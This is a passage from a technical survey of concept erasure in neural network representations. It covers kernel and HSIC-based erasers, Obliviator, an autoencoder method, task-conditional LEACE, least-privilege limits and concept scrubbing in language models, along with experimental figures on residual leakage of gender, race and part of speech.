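The strongest of many decoders tends to look slightly better than it is, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores partly selects for luck. Öztürk and colleagues allow for this by counting anything up to 52.5% as near chance for gender. The size of the test set also limits how small a leak can be detected. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about $1/\sqrt n$, so finding a leak of one percentage point takes about 10,000 test examples.

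### Why linear erasure in a kernel space is not enough

One way to extend linear erasure is to replace each vector $x$ with a much longer list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as squares and products of its activations, and erase linearly there. A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that gives the inner product of two such feature vectors without computing the features themselves, so even infinitely many features are manageable. A linear decoder on the features is a nonlinear decoder on $x$, but defeating every linear decoder on one set of features may not defeat other nonlinear decoders.

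The one-number embedding shows why it doesn't. Its value is −1, 0 or 1, with 0 far more common among men. Take the features $\varphi(x)=(x,\,x^2)$. The average of $x$ is zero for both genders, but the average of $x^2$ is 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. The two features are uncorrelated, so LEACE replaces $x^2$ with its overall average and leaves $x$ alone:

$$(x,\;x^2)\;\longmapsto\;(x,\;0.5).$$

The means now match, and no linear decoder of these two features can beat guessing under log loss. But the recipient still has $x$ and can square it again, which gives the same 80% accuracy as before.

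Adding more features does not solve this, because the edit turns $\varphi(x)$ into a new vector, and the recipient can compute new features of that vector. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* notes that the approach would guarantee independence if the features made the representation approximately Gaussian, since jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Real features are not guaranteed to do this. Öztürk and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ravfogel and others in which kernel erasure protected against one nonlinear adversary but not others.

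### Measuring dependence with HSIC

What matters is whether any features computed after the edit still differ between the groups. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures this for all the features of a chosen kernel at once. Let $R$ be the edited representation and $A$ the attribute, with features $\varphi(R)$ and $\psi(A)$. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,A)=\big\|\mathrm{Cov}\big(\varphi(R),\psi(A)\big)\big\|^2,$$

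the sum of the squared covariances between the two sets of features. With $n$ examples, a standard estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}.$$

Here $K_{ij}$ is the kernel similarity between the representations of examples $i$ and $j$, $L_{ij}$ is the kernel similarity between their attributes, and $H$ subtracts the averages. The estimate is large when examples with the same attribute tend to have similar representations.

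For an attribute with two values, let $p$ be the share of examples with the first value, and let $\psi$ consist of one indicator for each value. The definition becomes

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(R,A)=2p^2(1-p)^2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_0\|^2,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average feature vectors of the two groups. If the only features are the activations themselves, HSIC is zero exactly when the group means match, which is linear guardedness again. For the one-number embedding this gives zero. Adding the square as a feature gives $2\times\tfrac1{16}\times0.6^2=0.045$, so HSIC now detects the dependence.

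A richer kernel can still miss differences between groups. Suppose one group takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the other takes 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 and 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both groups have mean 0 and mean square 1, so HSIC with the features $(x,x^2)$ is zero. But the value always identifies the group, because the groups have no values in common.

A kernel is characteristic if two different distributions always have different average feature vectors. The Gaussian kernel, $k(r,r')=\exp(-\|r-r'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, is one example. With characteristic kernels, HSIC is zero if and only if the representation and the attribute are independent. If they are independent, no decoder can beat guessing, however much data or computing power it has.

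That conclusion requires an HSIC of exactly zero, calculated from the true distribution. A small value guarantees much less, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* proves by scaling. Multiplying every representation by a nonzero number close to zero drives HSIC with a fixed Gaussian kernel towards zero, but loses no information because the multiplication can be reversed. An encoder trained to lower HSIC could therefore do so just by shrinking its output. The paper's method prevents this by first scaling every vector to the same length, but a small HSIC still does not put a limit on leakage.

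Computing every pairwise similarity also takes a lot of computation, so both erasers described below replace the Gaussian kernel with random features. Obliviator uses between 1,500 and 6,000, and the newer method, an autoencoder, uses 16,384. No finite set of features is characteristic for continuous vectors, but this seems to matter little in the experiments. Training the autoencoder with the exact kernel instead changed the difference between task accuracy and leakage by at most 1.9 points under matched settings.

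### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Obliviator reduces HSIC between the vectors and the unwanted attribute in repeated rounds of two steps. The first step trains a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to transform the vectors so that this HSIC falls. The loss also rewards dependence on the original vectors, on the vectors at the start of the round and, if labels are available, on the task that the vectors should still support. The second step finds functions of the network's output that have zero covariance with the attribute but vary strongly with the information worth keeping. The values of these functions are the input to the next round. A single encoder trained on the same loss stalled before erasure was complete, even with four hidden layers.

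The experiments use three datasets. Bias in Bios contains short biographies, where the task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has and the attribute to hide is gender. The other two contain tweets, where the task is to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user. The attribute to hide in both is race, with labels inferred from dialect rather than self-reported. The vectors come from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and DeepMoji, an older model trained to predict emojis.

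For each eraser, the researchers trained three neural networks from different random starts and seven support vector machines with different settings, then reported the highest of the ten accuracies. They compared Obliviator with five earlier methods, including INLP. The table shows how many percentage points above chance this accuracy remained on BERT vectors after erasure with the best earlier method.

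| Dataset and attribute | BERT fine-tuned for the task, task labels available | BERT unchanged, no task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, mentions (race) | 12 | 12 |
| Tweets, sentiment (race) | 13 | 9 |
| Biographies (gender) | 14 | 8 |

Obliviator brought the same decoders close to chance in every case. That alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers kept running rounds until these decoders failed. They also attacked the erased representations with a network of five hidden layers and with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and neither did better than the original ten decoders. The deeper network could not fit its training labels much better than chance. This is a useful sign because a flexible decoder can usually memorise its training examples unless the two groups lie very close together.

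Complete erasure can greatly reduce accuracy on other tasks. One experiment used DeepMoji vectors of tweets and varied how strongly race and sentiment were related. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. The table shows sentiment accuracy before erasure and after Obliviator had lowered the accuracy of predicting race to 55%.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Before | After |
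|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The researchers attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of HSIC, but some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose there are equal numbers of happy and sad tweets. In the 80% version, four fifths of the tweets in one dialect are happy, compared with one fifth in the other. A classifier whose predictions are independent of dialect must label the same share of tweets "happy" in both, so it must be wrong for at least 30% of tweets overall. No eraser could achieve full independence on data with that skew and still allow more than 70% accuracy, however good its estimate of HSIC.

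With DeepSeek's vectors and profession labels, Obliviator kept much more information about people's professions than it did with BERT's. The researchers conclude that the loss of profession information partly reflects how a particular model mixes gender and profession, not only how the two are related in the world.

### An autoencoder with a conditional guarantee

The eraser in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, is simpler. It consists of an encoder that turns the original vector $X$ into a code $R=e(X)$ and a decoder that tries to rebuild $X$ from the code and the true value of the attribute $A$. Training minimises

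$$\mathbb E\,\|X-d(R,A)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(R,A).$$

The decoder receives the attribute directly, so the code does not need to contain it. The first term favours codes that keep all other information, and the second penalises codes that keep the attribute. After training, the custodian releases only the code. Unlike Obliviator's stronger version, the method needs no task labels.

The paper's guarantee concerns an ideal case with two conditions: the decoder reconstructs $X$ perfectly, and the code is independent of the attribute. Because the encoder computes $R$ from $X$ alone, knowing $A$ as well as $X$ says nothing more about $R$. The information that the code keeps about $X$ is therefore

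$$I(X;R)=I(A;R)+I(X;R\mid A)=H(X\mid A)-H(X\mid R,A),$$

where the second step uses $I(A;R)=0$. Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. The code then keeps $H(X\mid A)$, which is the most that any function of $X$ can keep while remaining independent of the attribute.

Protection against every decoder comes entirely from independence, which the theorem assumes. Reconstruction adds the guarantee that the code loses nothing unnecessarily. The theorem therefore explains why the two terms are the right ones to aim for, but a custodian cannot use it to determine whether a particular trained code is safe. The researchers write that training "is not guaranteed to reach the ideal population conditions", because it works with finite samples and a loss that may have many local minima.

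The setting also assumes that the vector $X$ is a function of the attribute and a remainder $U$, that both can be recovered from $X$, and that $U$ is independent of the attribute. If most nurses in a set of biographies are women, independence fails because profession is part of the remainder but also reveals something about gender. In a simulation, the researchers tied one of three hidden quantities more and more closely to the attribute. A probe for the attribute stayed at chance throughout, but the code gradually lost information about the tied quantity and kept almost all information about the other two.

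The paper also shows that if small changes in $X$ can cause only small changes in the recovered remainder, a code with a small reconstruction error preserves the remainder almost fully. It gives no corresponding bound on leakage when independence is only approximate.

In the experiments, the code has 512 numbers. The next table compares the autoencoder with Obliviator on Bias in Bios, at about the same accuracy for predicting gender. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time.

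| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession, unedited | Profession, Obliviator | Profession, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | not given | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 84.8% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama | about 63% | 83.4% | 66–74% | 81% |

The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions without and with profession labels. The autoencoder's advantage is large, but its leakage in the Llama row is still more than nine points above guessing, so its high accuracy on professions comes with substantial leakage. The researchers trained every method with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best balance between task accuracy and leakage. This treats the methods equally, but makes all of their results look better than those of a typical run.

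The amount of information recovered again varied with the type of decoder. For gender in the biographies, a network with four hidden layers reached 55.6% accuracy, a support vector machine 54.3% and a nearest-neighbour decoder 56.8%. For race in the tweets about mentions, where guessing gives 50.1%, the same decoders reached 52.9%, 56.0% and 57.3%. Testing the tweets with only the network would therefore have revealed a leak of 2.8 points above guessing, instead of the 7.2 points found with the nearest-neighbour decoder.

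In the most revealing check, which uses no decoder, the researchers calculated HSIC between the code and the attribute on new data, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values chance would produce. They rejected independence if the real value exceeded about 95% of the shuffled ones. They repeated the test on 20 separate samples of each size, so they would expect about one rejection at each size if the code were independent of the attribute.

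| Tweets per sample | Unedited BERT | Code, mentions | Code, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The code looks independent of race in samples of 1,000 tweets, but at least half the samples of 5,000 show that it isn't. The method greatly weakened the dependence without removing it, and a study that stopped at 1,000 tweets would have missed the dependence that remained. The same can happen with decoders, which is the reason to plot their scores against the number of labels.

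### How to word a null result

A failed attack supports a statement about the decoders that failed. From the figures for the biographies, one could write:

Three kinds of nonlinear decoder predicted recorded gender from the code with at most 56.8% accuracy on test biographies. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7%. The decoders were a network with four hidden layers, a support vector machine tried with seven settings, and a nearest-neighbour decoder tried with two settings.

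A complete version of the claim would also give the number of labelled biographies used for training. The stronger claim that "the code contains no gender information" would require the code to be independent of gender, which the permutation tests did not confirm for the tweets.

Öztürk and colleagues write that "an attacker at chance is not evidence of removal". They define leakage as the best score among four families of decoders: linear decoders, deep networks, nearest neighbours and support vector machines. They trained the decoders on labelled templates from VGGFace2, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on predicting the attributes of different people in other collections.

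Their eraser, TEMPER, is a linear map that reduces each template to fewer numbers. It lowered gender leakage to at most 52.5%. When set to wrongly accept one in 1,000 pairs of different people, the system accepted 82.4% of genuine matches with erasure and 97.6% without it. The researchers did not credit all of the drop in leakage to their training method. A plain reduction to 22 numbers, which used no gender labels, lowered leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, while TEMPER, also using 22 numbers, lowered it to 52.2%. Shorter templates therefore accounted for more than 80% of the drop.

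They then gave the attackers better data, training them on half of the people in each test collection and scoring them on the other half. One gender setting stayed near chance, while another rose from 51.7% to 53.6%. For ethnicity, with four groups and a guessing rate of 25%, every setting exceeded their near-chance limit of 27.5%, and one that had looked moderately safe rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. They therefore state that the near-chance result for ethnicity holds only for attackers trained on VGGFace2. A custodian could not rely on that result if attackers might have photographs more like the protected ones.

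Their claim also excludes attackers who already have a labelled template of the person they want to know about. No eraser could protect against those attackers without also preventing recognition, because an attacker who can identify the person from a new template already knows that person's recorded gender.

Tai states each claim for a particular way of splitting the data. In EEG recordings from 20 people, decoders could recover frequency content from the embeddings of a model called BIOT. The correlation was 0.86 above the controls when the same people appeared in training and testing, and about 0.48 above them when the decoders were trained on 13 people and tested on the other seven. The second figure supports a broader claim because it shows clear leakage about people who were not in the decoders' training data.

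An attacker who already had recordings of all the candidates could use the decoded frequencies to identify the right person 91.6% of the time. Tai does not claim that the attacker could identify new people, since they would not be among the candidates. On another dataset, of sleep recordings from 13 people, accuracy was only 13.6%.

The audit also checked for copies of the original recordings and found none. Its attempts to identify which examples had been used in training ranged from chance to moderate success, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.70. Someone who had run only those tests might have approved the embeddings for release. Tai reports that the evidence does not show that anyone can reconstruct the recordings, but does not claim that nobody can. Tai also writes that the audit's formal results "do not certify privacy".

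## When the recipient knows more or computes further

Suppose an absence claim is true, and no linear decoder can predict gender from an edited vector better than guessing. The claim covers only that vector and linear decoders. A recipient may run a classifier on the vector and then analyse its answers, or combine the vector with something they already know. If the edit happens inside a network, the remaining layers also process the edited vector further.

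### Classifiers that use a guarded vector

Custodians sometimes erase gender from representations so that a later classifier, such as one that predicts professions, will ignore it. Earlier papers had implied that linear erasure works if that classifier is also linear. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that whether it works depends on how many classes the classifier can predict.

A two-answer linear classifier cuts the space of vectors in two and answers "yes" on one side. Someone who sees only the answer can guess one gender for "yes" and the other for "no", do the reverse, or ignore the answer. A linear decoder could make any of these guesses directly from the vector, so if no linear decoder guesses gender well, seeing the answer doesn't help someone guess it.

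Their theorem makes this precise for discretised log-linear models, a simplified class that can output only the probabilities $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the vector contains less than $\varepsilon$ of usable information about gender for this class, the yes-or-no answer does too.

The simplification matters in the three-coordinate example, where LEACE left the vectors $(v, zv)$, with $z$ the attribute and $v$ an unrelated sign. The two groups have equal means, so an ordinary logistic decoder gains nothing. But a classifier that outputs "yes" when the coordinates sum to more than 1 does so only for $(1,1)$, where $z=+1$. After a "no", $z=+1$ has probability 1/3. The output therefore contains 0.31 bits about $z$, although the vector is linearly guarded.

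A second result, based on accuracy, covers such cases. If the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier predicts group membership more than $\varepsilon$ better than guessing, then the share of "yes" outputs from any linear yes-or-no classifier differs between the groups by at most $2\varepsilon$. The example reaches this limit. The best linear rule is 25 points more accurate than guessing, and the classifier outputs "yes" for half of one group and none of the other, a difference of 50 points.

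With more than two answers, the protection can fail completely. Take the same four vectors and a classifier with four classes, whose weights are

$$\theta_1=\alpha(1,1),\quad \theta_2=\alpha(-1,1),\quad \theta_3=\alpha(-1,-1),\quad \theta_4=\alpha(1,-1).$$

For each vector, the class whose weights point the same way scores $2\alpha$, the opposite class scores $-2\alpha$, and the other two score 0. With $\alpha=3$, softmax gives the highest-scoring class a probability of 99.5%.

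| Vector | Predicted class | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | $+1$ |
| $(-1,1)$ | 2 | $-1$ |
| $(-1,-1)$ | 3 | $+1$ |
| $(1,-1)$ | 4 | $-1$ |

A second linear classifier that sees only the predicted class can recover $z$ without error by answering $+1$ for classes 1 and 3 and $-1$ for classes 2 and 4. The four scores are linear functions of a guarded vector, so a linear decoder cannot use them to predict $z$. $z$ becomes recoverable only when the first classifier chooses the largest score, which is a nonlinear step.

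Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the construction to any set of linear cuts. If every region between the cuts contains only one value of the attribute, a classifier with one class per region can reveal the attribute almost perfectly. To test whether real vectors come close to this condition, they used BERT vectors of biographies edited with R-LACE, and trained a classifier with up to 64 classes together with a second one that predicted gender from the chosen class. With four to eight classes, the pair recovered nearly all the information about gender.

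The classes in this experiment were learned solely to reveal gender and did not correspond to professions. The two classifiers together amount to a small network with a hidden layer, and linear guardedness does not cover such networks. The experiment shows that a multiclass classifier can leak a linearly erased attribute, but not that an ordinary profession classifier will. Classifiers that chose between two professions leaked much less about gender when they were trained only to predict the profession than when they were trained to reveal gender.

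An experiment in *LEACE* is closer to ordinary use. For each of the 28 professions, it compares the percentage of women whose profession a classifier identifies correctly with the percentage for men. The typical gap (the root mean square over professions) was 0.198 before erasure and 0.084 after gender was erased from the vectors. Refitting the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158 and improved accuracy by less than one point. The gap can grow even when women and men have the same mean vector overall, because it compares them within each profession.

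### Side information

A recipient who knows one more fact can undo even protection against an omniscient adversary. Let $W$ and $Z$ be independent fair bits, and suppose the custodian wants to hide $Z$ and releases

$$E'=W\oplus Z,$$

which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Whatever $Z$ is, $E'$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so nobody who sees only $E'$ can do better than a coin toss. A recipient who also knows $W$ can compute $Z=W\oplus E'$ with certainty. The mutual information between $E'$ and $Z$ is zero, but given $W$ it is a full bit.

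Cryptographers call this a one-time pad, with $W$ as the key. The vectors $(v,zv)$ have the same structure, with the first coordinate as the key to the second.

He and colleagues use the XOR example to explain why a custodian should ask what a release adds to the facts a recipient may already know. In their hospital scenario, $W$ is the diagnosis of pneumothorax and $Z$ is the presence of a chest tube. Most patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, so a recipient can infer a good deal about the tube from the diagnosis alone. He and colleagues call this imputation, and no edit to the embeddings can prevent it if the recipient has the diagnosis. Conditional leakage is the additional information the embedding gives about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

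### Why global and conditional guardedness conflict

When the task and the attribute are independent, a custodian can hope to satisfy both versions of linear guardedness, which require equal means in the two attribute groups overall and within each diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that when the two are associated, no representation can satisfy both versions and still let a linear decoder predict the task.

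Suppose a linear score averages $g_1$ for patients with a pneumothorax and $g_0$ for the rest, and that within each diagnosis the average is the same with and without a tube. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of patients with a tube who have a pneumothorax, and $\pi_0$ the corresponding share of patients without one. Then the overall averages of the two tube groups differ by

$$(\pi_1-\pi_0)(g_1-g_0).$$

Global guardedness requires this to be zero, so either the diagnosis is unrelated to the tube, or $g_1=g_0$ and the score carries no linear information about the diagnosis.

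In the hospital data, $\pi_1$ is 0.88 and $\pi_0$ is 0.11, so a global eraser that keeps some of the linear signal about the diagnosis has to offset a large difference. If it shifts both diagnoses equally, it creates conditional leakage, because patients with a tube end up lower than patients with the same diagnosis and no tube, by 0.77 of the distance between the diagnoses.

The shift also damages the task unevenly. Assume that the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, and that within each tube group a linear decoder separates the diagnoses with an AUC of 0.90. After the shift, the AUC for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from healthy lungs without a tube falls to

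$$\Phi\big((1-0.77)\,\Phi^{-1}(0.90)\big)\approx 0.62.$$

A stronger eraser would not resolve the conflict. If the release is fully independent of $Z$, any score that depends on the diagnosis must also depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The problem can also occur when the task and attribute are independent, as in the XOR release.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues therefore change what the eraser removes. Their method, task-conditional LEACE, equalises the means within each value of the task and leaves the overall means alone. Let $\rho_w$ be the share of patients with a tube among those with diagnosis $w$, and define

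$$T_w=\begin{cases}Z-\rho_w&\text{if }W=w,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Applying LEACE to the pair $(T_0,T_1)$ instead of $Z$ removes the covariance between the embedding and the tube within each diagnosis. This deletes at most two directions, while LEACE on $Z$ deletes one. The custodian needs diagnosis and tube labels to fit the eraser, but the result is a single linear map plus a shift, which works on new images without labels.

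The first test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand and embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The attackers received the true diagnosis along with the embedding, and were scored only on comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis. "Stronger attacker" means the linear decoder or the neural network, whichever did better on validation data in each round of cross-validation. All figures are AUCs on patients not used for fitting.

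| | Unedited | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, stronger attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear decoder | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the stronger attacker still reached 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the embedding revealed something beyond the diagnosis. A custodian could easily have missed this and concluded that the release was safe, because an attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone provides.

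Task-conditional LEACE did not reduce this leakage, but it recovered 76% of the accuracy that linear decoders had lost to LEACE. Most of that loss had been on treated patients, as the theory predicts. The linear decoder's AUC for distinguishing treated pneumothoraces from healthy lungs without a tube fell from about 0.95 to 0.61 with LEACE, but only to 0.89 with the task-conditional version. Neural networks lost little with either eraser because they could still decode the diagnosis, but they could also still decode the presence of the tube.

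The linear attacker did slightly better against the eraser designed to stop it, probably because the eraser was fitted on too little data. Very few patients have a tube without a pneumothorax, so the researchers had to estimate one of the eraser's directions in 768 dimensions from about 100 examples. When they fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they released, the linear attacker's AUCs for the two diagnoses were 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after task-conditional LEACE. This is what the theorem predicts, but a custodian who wants to protect future patients cannot fit the eraser on their embeddings.

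With two other image models, the neural network alone reached 0.723 and 0.731 among patients with the same diagnosis after LEACE. The task-conditional version changed these figures by at most 0.01.

The second test used face photographs from CelebA, a collection labelled with facial attributes. Linear attackers had scored only slightly above chance on these photographs after LEACE. He and colleagues chose 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute as the task and the other as the secret. Knowing the task label helped the linear attackers a little. With CLIP, one of the four image models, a linear attacker reached an average AUC of 0.579 within task groups, and 0.619 for the one-third of pairs whose attributes were most strongly associated.

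The erasure barely affected the neural networks' scores. Without the task label, they scored between 0.863 and 0.903, depending on the image model. With the label, the stronger attacker scored between 0.860 and 0.900 within task groups, so LEACE left more than 90% of the conditional leakage in place for every model. Task-conditional LEACE lowered these scores by less than 0.01.

Its advantage for the task was also less clear than on the X-rays. For strongly associated pairs of task and secret attribute, it removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE causes when a linear decoder compares people who differ in the attribute. For weakly associated pairs, it was slightly worse than LEACE. The planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A custodian has little reason to prefer it unless the task and the attribute are strongly related.

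*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also fitted separate linear probes within each task class and found that low overall leakage does not generally mean low leakage within the classes. An audit should include this check whenever recipients know the task label or can predict it, and enabling that prediction is usually the purpose of the release.

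### Revealing nothing but the task

A more ambitious aim is a representation that reveals the task label and nothing else, whatever attribute an attacker might care about. This applies the least-privilege principle from computer security, that each program should have only the access its job requires. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) defines the principle for representations and proves that it conflicts with usefulness.

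Let $R$ be the representation, $W$ the task label and $S$ any attribute of the example. An attacker who knows the label can already guess $S$ with some accuracy, which they call the fundamental leakage of the task. The representation satisfies the principle with parameter $\gamma$ if, for every possible $S$,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{best guess from }R\text{ and }W\text{ is right}]}{\Pr[\text{best guess from }W\text{ is right}]}\le 2^{\gamma}.$$

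The theorem assumes that every label has nonzero probability for every input. Under this assumption, the representation cannot multiply the accuracy of predicting the task by more than $2^\gamma$ either. For example, if it raises accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, then for some attribute it raises the accuracy of an attacker who knows the label by a factor of about 1.8 or more.

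Knowing the label does not limit the leakage because, under the assumption, the label never rules out any input. Suppose that half the photographs in a set show a smile, that labellers mislabel 10% of the set, and that the representation is a single bit for whether the face smiles. Even this one bit, combined with the label, reveals which photographs the labellers got wrong.

The affected attribute may be one that nobody cares about. In this example, $S$ could be "mislabelled" for the wrongly labelled photographs and one of nine randomly assigned groups for the rest. An attacker who sees only the label can guess $S$ correctly at most 10% of the time. An attacker who also has the bit can identify every mislabelled photograph and guess among the nine groups for the rest, which is right 20% of the time. The factor is 2, so the bit violates the principle for any $\gamma$ below 1, even though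 this seems to harm no one.

The theorem therefore rules out the promise to leak "nothing else", but a custodian may still be able to hide a particular attribute. The theorem does not apply if the input fully determines the label, since the custodian can then release just the label. Stadler and colleagues argue that their assumption that the input does not fully determine the label is realistic for subjective labels such as "attractive" and for labels that contain errors.

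Their experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond contrived attributes. They trained image classifiers on about 8,400 labelled photographs of faces, with each of 12 attributes in turn as the task. For every task, the last layer's activations helped an attacker who knew the task label to infer at least one other attribute, and by a larger factor than they helped to predict the task label. For instance, the activations of a classifier trained to detect smiles revealed whether a person was labelled as white. Training the network to hide the most exposed attribute reduced that leak, but another attribute then leaked more. A custodian should name the attributes that a release protects and not assume that the protection extends to others.

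### The network's own later layers

When researchers erase an attribute from a layer inside a network, the recipient is the rest of the network, which is a deeper decoder than any linear probe. The vectors $(v,zv)$ show how little computation it takes to restore the attribute. Call the two coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. A hidden layer with two rectified linear units can compute

$$\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2)=|x_1+x_2|,$$

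which is 2 when $z=+1$ and 0 when $z=-1$. After this layer, a linear probe can read the attribute perfectly again.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) measured such recovery in BERT. It used INLP to remove part-of-speech information (12 tags) from one layer, ran the remaining layers, and trained new probes on them. When the word was not masked, removing the tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 46 points for the upper layers. One likely reason for the recovery is that the edited vectors still largely identified the word, so later layers could compute its tag again.

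Recovery was harder when a mask hid the word. After tag information was removed from the second layer, probes on later layers reached only 33–42% accuracy, compared with about 32% for always guessing the most common tag. How well a network can restore an attribute therefore depends on what other information it has. The galaxy model in which a single attention step restored an erased quantity is an extreme case.

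Even if the later layers restore an attribute, they may not use it. *Amnesic Probing* therefore also measured how erasure changed BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information from BERT's final layer reduced its accuracy in predicting a hidden word from 57.0% to 33.3%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 54.6%.

After the edit, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. In 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. Random damage would be unlikely to produce this pattern, so it is good evidence that BERT's predictions depended on part of speech.

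To erase a finer attribute, the grammatical relation between words, INLP had to delete so many directions that deleting random ones did just as much damage, so the test could not show whether the model uses that attribute. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated this kind of experiment with two erasers that delete far fewer directions. Both passed the paper's checks that the damage came from removing the targeted information, while INLP did not.

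### Concept scrubbing

If later layers can restore an attribute, one response is to erase it again at every layer. *LEACE* calls this concept scrubbing and fits the erasers in order:

1. Run a sample of text through the network up to the first layer, and fit a LEACE eraser to the activations there.
2. Apply the eraser, and feed the edited activations to the layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to what comes out, apply it, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

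The order matters because each edit changes the activations in all later layers. An eraser fitted to the unedited network would equalise the wrong means.

The experiment removed part of speech from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families, with 160 million to 30 billion parameters. It used about four million tokens of text to fit the erasers and another four million to test the models. The table gives the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using each model's predictions, so lower is better. SAL is an earlier eraser that also achieves linear guardedness but does not account for correlations between activations. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

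| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
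| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing with LEACE more than doubled the loss of every model, while erasing the same number of random directions at each layer had almost no effect. The paper takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The results do show that the models depend on the directions LEACE removed.

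The results show less clearly how much of the damage comes from losing part of speech. LEACE and SAL both make the tags unreadable to linear decoders, yet SAL did much more damage, so a good part of its effect must come from destroying other information. LEACE can also destroy unrelated information that shares a direction with the attribute, as it did with the sign $u$ in the three-coordinate example. Three of the Pythia models did worse after scrubbing than the predictor based on token frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use token frequency, so scrubbing probably disrupted these models in other ways too. Random directions are a weak control for this, because they probably matter less to the network than directions that separate nouns from verbs.

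Scrubbing also does not guarantee that the model has stopped using part of speech. Each eraser blocks only linear decoders of the activations at one point, and the computation between two erasers is nonlinear. A layer could recover the attribute with a few hidden units, as with $|x_1+x_2|$, and use it to compute its output. It could also pass the attribute on in a product such as $zv$, which the next eraser would not remove. The model's final softmax covers tens of thousands of tokens, and Ravfogel and colleagues showed that even four options can be enough to reveal a linearly guarded attribute.

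For the same reason, a model may still use an attribute even if scrubbing it has no effect on the model's predictions. *LEACE* states that guardedness rules out use of the attribute only if the decoder class is expressive enough relative to the network, and linear decoders of a transformer's activations are not expressive enough.

The paper proposes testing narrower concepts and measuring behaviour more specifically than by overall loss, for example by counting the determiners that turned into nouns and verbs. It also suggests scrubbing during training, so that a network learns to work without an attribute, but leaves open whether the network would instead learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly, which would evade the erasers. The small text classifier trained to hide "country" from a linear adversary did learn a nonlinear encoding of it.

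## Why failed decoders cannot stand for all decoders

If every decoder that a custodian tries on an edited embedding scores at chance, the attribute may be gone, or it may remain in a form that takes more labels to learn than the custodian had, that ordinary training does not find, or that no feasible computation can decode without a key. The difference matters because an attacker may have more labels, a better search method, or the key.

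### Two worlds with the same data

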